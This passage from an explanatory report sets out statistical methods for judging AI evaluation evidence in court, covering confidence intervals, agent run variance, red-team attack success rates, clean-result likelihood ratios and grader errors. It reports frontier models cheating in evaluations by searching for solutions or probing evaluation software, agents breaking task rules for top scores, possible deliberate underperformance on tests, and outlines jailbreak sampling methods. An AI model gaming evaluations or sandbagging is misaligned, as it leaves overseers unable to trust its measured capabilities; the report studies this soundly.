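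The NIST report also demonstrates the *generalized linear mixed model*, a method that other fields have used for years but AI evaluators seldom use. The analyst fits an equation instead of averaging scores. In the equation, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are treated as random draws from a common distribution. Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on three tests. When the equation fit the data well, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals.

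The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, only some of which an analyst can check, and an opposing expert can challenge any of them. In a state whose courts still require general acceptance, the expert might add that few AI evaluators use this method, although one could fairly respond that it has long been used in other fields.

Mixed models also help a tester decide whether to add questions or repeat runs. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their performance varied more from question to question. A tester who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions to the table set and from repeating runs on the logic set. The same analysis found that question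 writers' difficulty labels for a set of advanced science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so an expert cannot rely on the writers' labels to show that a test has a fair mix of easy and hard tasks.

### Small samples

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 works because, by the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few results, they may not. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Specialized tests are often that small because writing good questions requires expensive experts.

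Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results with between 3 and 100 questions each. They set the true success rates themselves, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also performed poorly in small samples. When a model fails every question, the ordinary interval has zero width, as if the true success rate were known to be exactly zero. This is a serious problem for evaluations that find no sign of a dangerous capability.

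They compared three alternatives. The *exact* interval, also known as Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve and tends to be wider than necessary. The *Wilson* approximation works well even with few questions. A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior assumption, for example that every success rate is equally likely, and updates it with the results.

Take a model that succeeds once on each of two exercises out of 40, with a single run at each:

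| Method | 95% interval for 2 successes in 40 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (bell curve) | −1.8% to 11.8% |
| Exact | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 1.5% to 16.5% |

The ordinary interval includes success rates below zero, which are impossible. Its upper end is also about five points too low, and the upper end is what a court would care about if the developer offered the result as evidence of safety.

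The Bayesian interval has an advantage in front of a jury. People often take a 95% confidence interval to mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being inside it. A 95% Bayesian interval does mean that if one accepts the prior, though the other side can dispute the prior.

In their basic form, none of the three intervals accounts for related tasks or repeated runs. Chandrahas (2026) makes this point in *evalci*, a paper on free software that computes Wilson and exact intervals. Both intervals assume independent scores, so for grouped results the software resamples whole groups instead. In the hacking example, an exact interval for 300 successes in 1,000 runs goes from about 27% to 33%, but like the first margin, it wrongly treats the runs as independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow when there is little data, and they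 recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups. The example has only 40 families, so even the 8.3-point margin may be slightly too small.

### How much agents vary from run to run

Most hacking evaluations test an *agent*, which is a model connected to tools by a program called a *scaffold*. The agent acts, looks at the result and acts again, perhaps hundreds of times. Small differences early in a run can therefore have large effects by the end.

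*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of how much scores vary between runs. It used 500 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a popular test in which an agent repairs real software. The researchers combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 configurations and ran each one ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer that ran the test once could have reported the best score, the worst or any in between.

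Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the way servers group requests still produced different outputs from identical inputs. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

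All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so this spread reflects only within-task variance. Solving Miller's formula for that variance gives about 0.11, half of the total, for one configuration that averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. It gives about 0.06, a quarter of the total, for a stronger model that averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The 0.06 in the hacking example is therefore realistic, but a less consistent agent could have nearly twice as much.

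Bjarnason and colleagues also measured success over repeated attempts. The configuration that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell whether an attack worked and can repeat it. An expert who quotes a success rate should say how many attempts it allows.

Scores can vary so much between runs of the same task that they hide the difference between products. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result by how often it ranked a delayed flight above a punctual one. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Scores from identical runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of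 the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two combinations that used the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A tester who kept only the best run would probably have kept one that broke the rules. The same could happen in a hacking test, so someone should read the record of an unexpected success before counting it.

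Overall scores can also vary less than the individual results behind them. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, five runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. This variation would matter in a lawsuit about one kind of attack, where the overall score is of little use. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes even less consistent agents. Among genuine attempts at its four tasks, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

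The newest models can be much more consistent, at least on tasks that are easy for them. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting on 50 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates an ordinary desktop computer. They ran the set with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). The score was 87.6% once and 91.6% four times. On 48 of the 50 tasks, the model got the same score in all five runs.

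Extra runs told the researchers very little here, but they would be wrong to conclude that the score is precise as a measure of computer use in general. Astra got full marks on 87.2% of attempts. If the 50 tasks were a random sample, the margin for tasks of this kind would be about nine points, nearly all of it from the choice of tasks. (The researchers picked the 50 to resemble the full set of 295, so nine points is only a rough guide.)

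### Evidence from dangerous-capability tests

All of these studies used ordinary tasks, such as repairing software or operating a desktop. Scores on hacking tasks may well vary similarly, since those tasks also require long chains of computer commands, but this is inferred only from the resemblance between the tasks. Scores on a chemistry or biology test made up of single questions could vary quite differently.

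*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) uses 155 cases to test whether agents can be led into unsafe actions. It ran 60 of the cases three times each, and the share of successful attacks stayed fairly stable. The repeated runs covered only one configuration, and they measured whether the agent behaved unsafely, not whether it has a dangerous skill.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, which aimed to improve testing methods more than to rate the models. The UK AI Security Institute led the part on hacking ability, which examined repeated attempts and reported 95% bootstrap intervals. A court could use intervals like these, although they may be too narrow if the number of tasks was small.

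Miller observed in 2024 that developers' own reports largely left out error bars for ordinary question-and-answer tests. He named the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as an exception, but thought its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored the grouping of questions. A litigant who gets the score for every run in discovery could compute the intervals that a developer left out, which isn't possible from a single published percentage.

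Even a correct interval accounts only for the factors the tester varied. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 tests and estimated how reliably each test ranks what it compares, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models regardless of scaffold. Because the data included so few scaffolds, even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. An expert who tested the product as the defendant sold it, scaffold included, therefore has much better support for comparing it with another product than for comparing the models inside them.

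## What does a harmful output prove, and what does a clean test prove?

The margins of error in the hacking example apply to the model's success rate, which is about 30% on tasks like these. But a plaintiff's expert may need to show only that the model *can* write working attack code or produce a nerve-agent recipe. A developer's expert may want to say that the model can't do these things, or that its safeguards will prevent it from doing them.

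One genuine output can prove that a model is able to do something. Estimating how often it does so requires a sample of attempts, which is subject to all the sources of variation described above. No number of attempts can prove that a model cannot or will not do something, although a clean result can put an upper bound on how often it happens under the conditions of the test.

### One output as proof of ability

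If a red-teamer gets a correct nerve-agent recipe from a model, the model can produce one, however many attempts it took. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof" of this kind, with no attempt to measure anything. An expert who offers a single output needs to show that it is real, correct and harmful, but doesn't need a confidence interval.

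Models can invent plausible procedures that would not work, so a harmful output may be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which invented answers fooled commonly used graders. A chemist can look for errors in a recipe but can't responsibly test it by making the chemical agent, so some doubt remains even about a recipe that looks right.

The answer may also have leaked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hides a string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to hack the system to find it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the evaluation software for the answer. The share of runs with such an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according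 to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Those figures count attempts, including failed ones, and the automated monitor that found them may have missed others. AISI reads the transcripts of its published evaluations by hand to keep cheating from inflating the scores. A litigant who has only the final score can't make that check. The transcript could help either side, because a model that breaks into the evaluation software has shown some hacking ability, though not the ability the task was meant to measure. Red-teamers can leak answers too, by putting the critical step into the prompt and then reporting the model's repetition of it as a finding.

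An output can be genuine and accurate and still contain nothing that people couldn't already find. If a model repeats an encyclopedia article on nerve agents, the developer will argue that the model made no difference. To respond, the plaintiff's expert would have to compare the output with what was publicly available at the time.

Finally, the grader may have made a mistake. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on hacking tests run by language models, describes a red-team program that reported a large number of successful attacks. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the grader was searching for. Graders that match text this way flag 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers, by the paper's rough figures. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeeded, such a grader would flag 45 of them along with 285 harmless answers,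 so about 14% of the reported findings would be real.

A single finding can be checked by reading the output, so an expert should bring the full output to court, with the prompts, the settings and the exact version of the model. Repeating the attack is a weaker check. It can rule out a lucky guess, but a grader that misclassifies one refusal as a success will probably misclassify the next.

### From one success to a rate

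Red-teamers often report an *attack success rate*, usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. Studies differ in what they count as success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of the model's hacking ability, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. This proves the model can solve those 20, but not how reliably. For a different set of tasks, Irregular reports an average success rate of 59%, which is closer to the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

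Mixing the two kinds of figure can make one attack look far better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examined a 2023 comparison of two ways to *jailbreak* a model, or get it to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. The older method searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. The 2023 researchers drew one response per request with this method and reported a success rate of 31%. For their own method, they drew eight responses per request under each of 49 settings, used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392, and reported 89%.

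With that many tries, even a request with a small chance of working is very likely to succeed at least once. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a drug trial that measures two-year survival on the new treatment but three-year survival on the old one.

They also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They put 160 requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models and drew 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model reached 88%, but the two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be more resistant to repeated requests, but with any model whose output varies,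 drawing more responses gives more chances for a harmful one.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each estimates it accurately. An estimate can be inaccurate because the test requests are not harmful. In one study, all 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests on political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category against two OpenAI models, counting those successes as policy violations.

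It can also fail because the grader makes different mistakes on different systems. The rate a grader reports will on average be:

(share of harmful outputs it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless outputs it flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two systems each give harmful output half the time. On system A, the grader catches 76% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, but it will report harmful output rates of 46% for A and 60% for B, although the two are equally safe. In one published case, the choice of grader reversed which model appeared more vulnerable to an attack. The measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT grader.

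A plaintiff who claims that a rival's product was safer will probably offer this sort of comparison. The expert would need to test both products with the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same rule for counting success, and to check the grader against human judgment separately for each product. Published figures seldom support such a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave the definition of success ambiguous, and that a faulty comparison usually can't be repaired without detailed records of the individual outputs.

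### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of giving a harmful output on each trial. The chance that it gives none on one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gives none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the false negative rate of a test that passes a model only if none of the n trials produces a harmful output.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated these chances for tests of several sizes. The smallest size below, 520, is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight public test sets the paper reviews.

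| True rate of harmful output | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | In 2,100 | In 10,000 | In 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that gives harmful output once in 1,000 trials would pass the 520-request test 59% of the time. A product built on that model would give about 1,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. The chance that a model with a clean result is unsafe also depends on how likely it was to be unsafe before the test, so the 59% doesn't measure that chance.

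The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. One asks which value of p would make a clean result so unlikely that it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n trials without a harmful output, is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. For 520 trials, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174.

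An expert should state the confidence level and whether the limit is one-sided or two-sided. The 0.57% is a one-sided 95% limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the kind in the previous section's table, is 0.71%, and a one-sided 99% limit is 0.88%. The shortcut is less accurate in small samples. After 12 clean trials, it gives 25%, while the exact limit is 22%.

Drug safety researchers have used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as part of the regulatory requirements for side effects that never appeared in a trial, so a judge is unlikely to find the formula novel. The dispute will be over whether the test was good enough to justify using the rule. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients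 the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions carry over easily to AI evaluations.

The drug safety literature also warns against overstating the risk. Because the limit depends only on sample size, a small trial can make an effect that nobody saw seem more frequent than it is. A plaintiff would make this mistake by telling a jury that a model that passed 520 trials "fails up to 0.57% of the time". The data are also compatible with a failure rate of zero.

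### Weighing a clean result

An upper limit excludes high rates, but it doesn't measure how far a court should change its mind about the model. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, as STRmix does for a DNA match. The ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the model is acceptable.

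Kaur supposes that an acceptable model gives harmful output half as often as an unsafe one because, according to the paper, safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If an unsafe model gives harmful output in 1 in 1,000 trials, it is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, times as likely as an acceptable model to produce a clean result in 520 trials. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would lower their probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 44%. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

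These are the ratios for a clean result and for a test with exactly one harmful output, converted from the units in which the paper reports them:

| Unsafe rate (the acceptable rate is half) | Likelihood ratio, no harmful output in 520 | Likelihood ratio, one harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
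| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

In the top right figure, a single harmful output in 520 trials counts as evidence that the model's rate is acceptable, because an unsafe model with a rate of 1 in 100 would give about five and an acceptable one between two and three. That output still proves that the model can do the harmful thing.

A clean result on a test of ordinary size is strong evidence when the harm is a common kind but nearly worthless when it is rare, and enlarging the test soon becomes impractical. Cutting the odds of the unsafe hypothesis relative to the acceptable one by a factor of ten requires 458 clean trials if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 4,602 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 46,049 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. Even a clean result at that size doesn't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does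 not claim that requests about chemical or biological weapons fall in this range, because nobody has reliable rates for them.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, should want a likelihood ratio of 0.01 before allowing release. That takes 915 clean trials at an unsafe rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. In a lawsuit, an expert could report the ratio and let the judge or jury decide the starting odds and how bad each error would be.

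Comparing two models takes more trials than testing one. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. A developer whose new version shows no significant improvement on a test of that size might well have halved the harm rate.

### Campaigns and positive controls

Fixed lists of prompts are a weak way to find rare behaviour. A skilled red-teamer adapts each attempt to the result of the last one, and may get a harmful output that thousands of standard prompts would miss. Kaur extends the calculation to adaptive red-teaming by replacing the harm rate with two detection rates, where *q*₁ is the chance that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and *q*₀ is the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is then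 [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

These rates are close to the error rates that courts consider under *Daubert*. The procedure's false negative rate is 1 − *q*₁, and its false positive rate is *q*₀.

The paper's illustrative values, which do not come from measurements of any real procedure, show how much depends on the difference between them:

| Procedure | Clean trials | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Likelihood ratio |
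|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 |
| Campaign that separates the models well | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |

One clean campaign of the first type provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from the fixed list. Five clean campaigns of the poorer type provide slightly less evidence than that one, even though both types succeed against 90% of unsafe models. If a campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, a clean result would provide no evidence. An attack success rate measured on unsafe models gives only *q*₁, so a developer cannot show that a clean result is meaningful by reporting that its red team usually succeeds.

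To estimate *q*₁, a tester needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. If the red team gets the harmful output from nine of ten such models, *q*₁ is about 90%. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them.

Without a control, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the ability or the test could not have detected it. AISI once ran a hacking evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, but a model that gave up quietly would have produced what looked like a clean result. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the challenges in Irregular's "Elite" tier, and those failures alone don't show whether a more capable model could have solved them in the same setup.

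AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides a better-controlled clean result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest simulated network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the same network in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in the 11 it completed, with an unrelated infrastructure problem stopping the twelfth. These successes show that the network was solvable and that the institute's software could record a success, so it is much harder to blame GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on a broken test. GPT-5.6 Sol may still have needed different prompts or more time than the newer models did. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.

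A control can mislead if it differs from the model in dispute. If the disputed model recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms, the procedure will detect less in it than in the control, and a clean result will seem like stronger evidence than it is. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

Testing only a few control models also makes the estimates imprecise. Suppose a red team succeeds against nine of ten unsafe models and one of ten acceptable ones, which suggests a likelihood ratio of 0.11 for one clean campaign. The exact 95% interval runs from about 56% to almost 100% for *q*₁, the success rate against unsafe models, and from almost zero to about 44% for *q*₀, the rate against acceptable ones. At the least favourable ends of both intervals, the ratio is about 0.8, which makes a clean campaign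 slightly weaker evidence than 520 clean prompts from the fixed list.

### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas depend on n, which an expert can inflate by counting the wrong thing. If a red-teamer sends 100 messages, each shaped by the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. A second trial requires a different operator, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, with nothing carried over from the first.

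Treating the 100 messages as independent trials gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of harmful output, but treating the campaign as one trial gives an upper limit of 95% on the rate at which such campaigns succeed, which is almost no information. Five clean campaigns would lower that limit to 45%. A developer who commissions one intensive week of red-teaming and finds nothing may have learned a good deal, but needs a measured detection rate to know how much.

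A published figure for an older model, Claude 2, shows the same confusion on a smaller scale. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts in 2023, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that the model gave a harmful response in four cases. Four in 328 prompts is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Kaur points out from the model card, the document Anthropic published with the model, that Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt. Anthropic does not report in the card how many of those 1,640 responses were harmful.

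If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been anywhere from four to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. A court would probably want this rate per response, because customers receive responses. The standard was also low, because in the four cases a response was only judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which doesn't necessarily mean it was dangerous.

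Even so, this disclosure was better than most. Kaur reviewed nine documents developers had published about their models and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the documents gave enough information to work out how far the trials depended on one another.

### Assumptions that an opponent could attack

Kaur assumed the harm rates used to calculate the likelihood ratios for fixed prompts. Published estimates for the most advanced models are scarce, and Kaur calls the assumed rates defensible but not authoritative. A stricter grader also raises the rate by counting more outputs as harmful, so fewer trials are needed to detect harm. An expert who says that 520 clean trials are enough is therefore relying on an assumption about the harm rate that those trials cannot confirm.

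Setting the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate matters too, though less. If an acceptable model never gave harmful output, the likelihood ratio for a clean result at an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. The clean result would then be somewhat stronger evidence, but a person who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should still think there was a 37% chance.

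The assumption that prompts are independent is a more serious weakness, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur considers this conversion an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence statistically instead, but any positive correlation makes a clean result more likely by chance.

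The hardest assumption to defend is that the test prompts resemble what users will send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. A clean result puts an upper limit on the rate of harm only for prompts like those in the test. If harm occurs only on requests the test writers didn't think of, the model could pass every trial and still regularly produce harmful outputs in use.

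However, the real requests in that comparison came from ordinary use, while test writers imitate attackers. AdvBench's prompts might differ greatly from everyday conversation and still be close to what a criminal would type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. A developer may have one in its own logs, which a plaintiff could request in discovery.

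## How often are graders wrong, and can scores be corrected?

The 30% success rate in the hacking example is the share of runs that a grader marked as successes. If the grader makes mistakes, the model's true success rate could be higher or lower, and more runs would not reveal the difference.

Grading errors are easier to measure than most errors in AI testing, because people can label a sample of the same outputs and count how often the grader disagrees with them. Recent studies have found automated graders that missed fewer than 2% of harmful outputs and others that missed more than 90%. Once evaluators know a grader's error rates, they can correct its scores with a formula from 1978. But the correction depends on the quality of the human labels, and it can be very inaccurate if they measured the error rates on a different model's outputs.

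### Four kinds of grader

Human experts can grade almost anything, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree with one another.

A *fixed check* is a rule that a program applies to every output. It works well when success leaves a definite trace, such as the hidden string in a hacking exercise. Harmful text leaves no such trace, so a common check looks for a stock refusal phrase at the start of the response. It counts any response without one as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which a model was supposed to write an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, but instead wrote a warning to parents to keep it away from their children. The warning contained no stock refusal, so the check recorded a successful attack.

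A *trained classifier* is a language model that developers have trained further on outputs labelled harmful or harmless. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions. An LLM judge is the easiest automated grader to set up for a new kind of output, but its verdicts can depend on the model and the wording of the instructions.

### Measures of agreement and error

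In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for AI models that accept spoken requests. A classifier from 2024, built on a small model with about 7 billion parameters, graded the responses. To check the classifier, annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing which model had produced them, whether the defence was on, or what the classifier had decided.

| | Classifier: safe | Classifier: unsafe | Total |
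|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of all outputs with matching labels | 454/500 = 90.8% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of unsafe outputs that the classifier flagged | 183/186 = 98.4% |
| Specificity | Share of safe outputs that it passed | 271/314 = 86.3% |
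| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that were unsafe | 183/226 = 81.0% |

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts the agreement rate for chance. The annotators called 62.8% of the responses safe and the classifier called 54.8% safe. Two graders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 51.2% of responses. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.908 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512), or 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

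By these measures the classifier did fairly well, but 43 of its 46 errors were false alarms, meaning it labeled a safe response unsafe. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. The rate of unsafe responses was 45.2% by the classifier's labels and 37.2% by the annotators' labels.

High agreement between graders can mean very little when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 10 outputs in 1,000, and only one output is on both lists. They agree on 98.2% of the outputs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.09. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess responses in English and in five translations. On advice in regulated fields such as finance,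 one judge's safety verdicts agreed across languages 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was also 0.09. The 98.7% is therefore very little evidence that the judge would recognize an unsafe response, though the low alpha doesn't prove that the judge was bad, since these statistics tend to fall when nearly every label is the same. For this reason, an expert should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

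### Measured errors on harmful requests

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated graders on 596 model outputs from the HarmBench test set. Three people had labelled each output, and Gao took the majority label as correct. By that standard, about 45% were harmful. The false alarm rates and the last column below are derived from the rates Gao published.

| Grader | Harmful outputs found | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision | Harm rate it would report |
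|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (13 billion parameters) | 97.4% | 16% | 0.835 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 0.810 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 1% | 0.940 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 1% | 0.889 | 3% |

A developer could have reported a harm rate of 3% and a plaintiff a rate of 53% from the same outputs. The two Qwen judges also had the best precision. They were usually right when they flagged an output, but they flagged very few, so reporting only precision could make a nearly useless judge look excellent.

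The three LLM judges are small models from 2024, and Gao did not tune their instructions, which may explain some of the misses. Davis and colleagues tested newer judges, also small (8 to 12 billion parameters), and the results were not much better. On outputs that people had already sorted by type, Gemma 4 12B wrongly flagged 38% of plain refusals and missed 30% of substantive harmful answers. Qwen 3.5 9B flagged 3% of the refusals but missed 74% of the harmful answers, and Ministral 3 8B flagged none and missed 82%.

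On the HarmBench outputs, the same three judges were wrong 30%, 44% and 43% of the time. A program that called every output harmless would have been wrong 45% of the time. The search for refusal phrases was wrong 30% of the time, the same as the best judge.

Davis and colleagues also ran one automated attack with three different judges and got reported success rates of 6%, 10% and 88%. The judge guided the attack as well as scoring it, so part of that range probably reflects real differences in how well the attack worked. They propose having a model read only the response, infer what request it would answer, and then compare that request with the original. This narrowed the range to 12 points and lowered the error on the HarmBench outputs to between 17% and 29%. The method almost never mistakes a refusal for a success, but it still misses many harmful answers.

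Some papers report two judges' scores side by side. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for its set of 10,389 attack conversations. A gap between the scores shows that at least one judge is wrong, but not which one. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

### When people disagree

A larger judge did better in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026). Two people labelled 288 outputs, chosen so that half carried a harmful label. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini agreed with one person on 82.3% of them and with the other on 81.2%. The two people agreed on only 76.0%, which is a kappa of about 0.5 if each called roughly half the outputs harmful.

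The two people agreed on 219 outputs and disagreed on 69. With only two possible labels, the judge matched exactly one of them on each of the 69. The published rates imply that it matched both people on 201 of the 219 outputs they agreed on, or 92%. So the judge did well on the clear cases, and much of its apparent error came from outputs the two people disagreed on.

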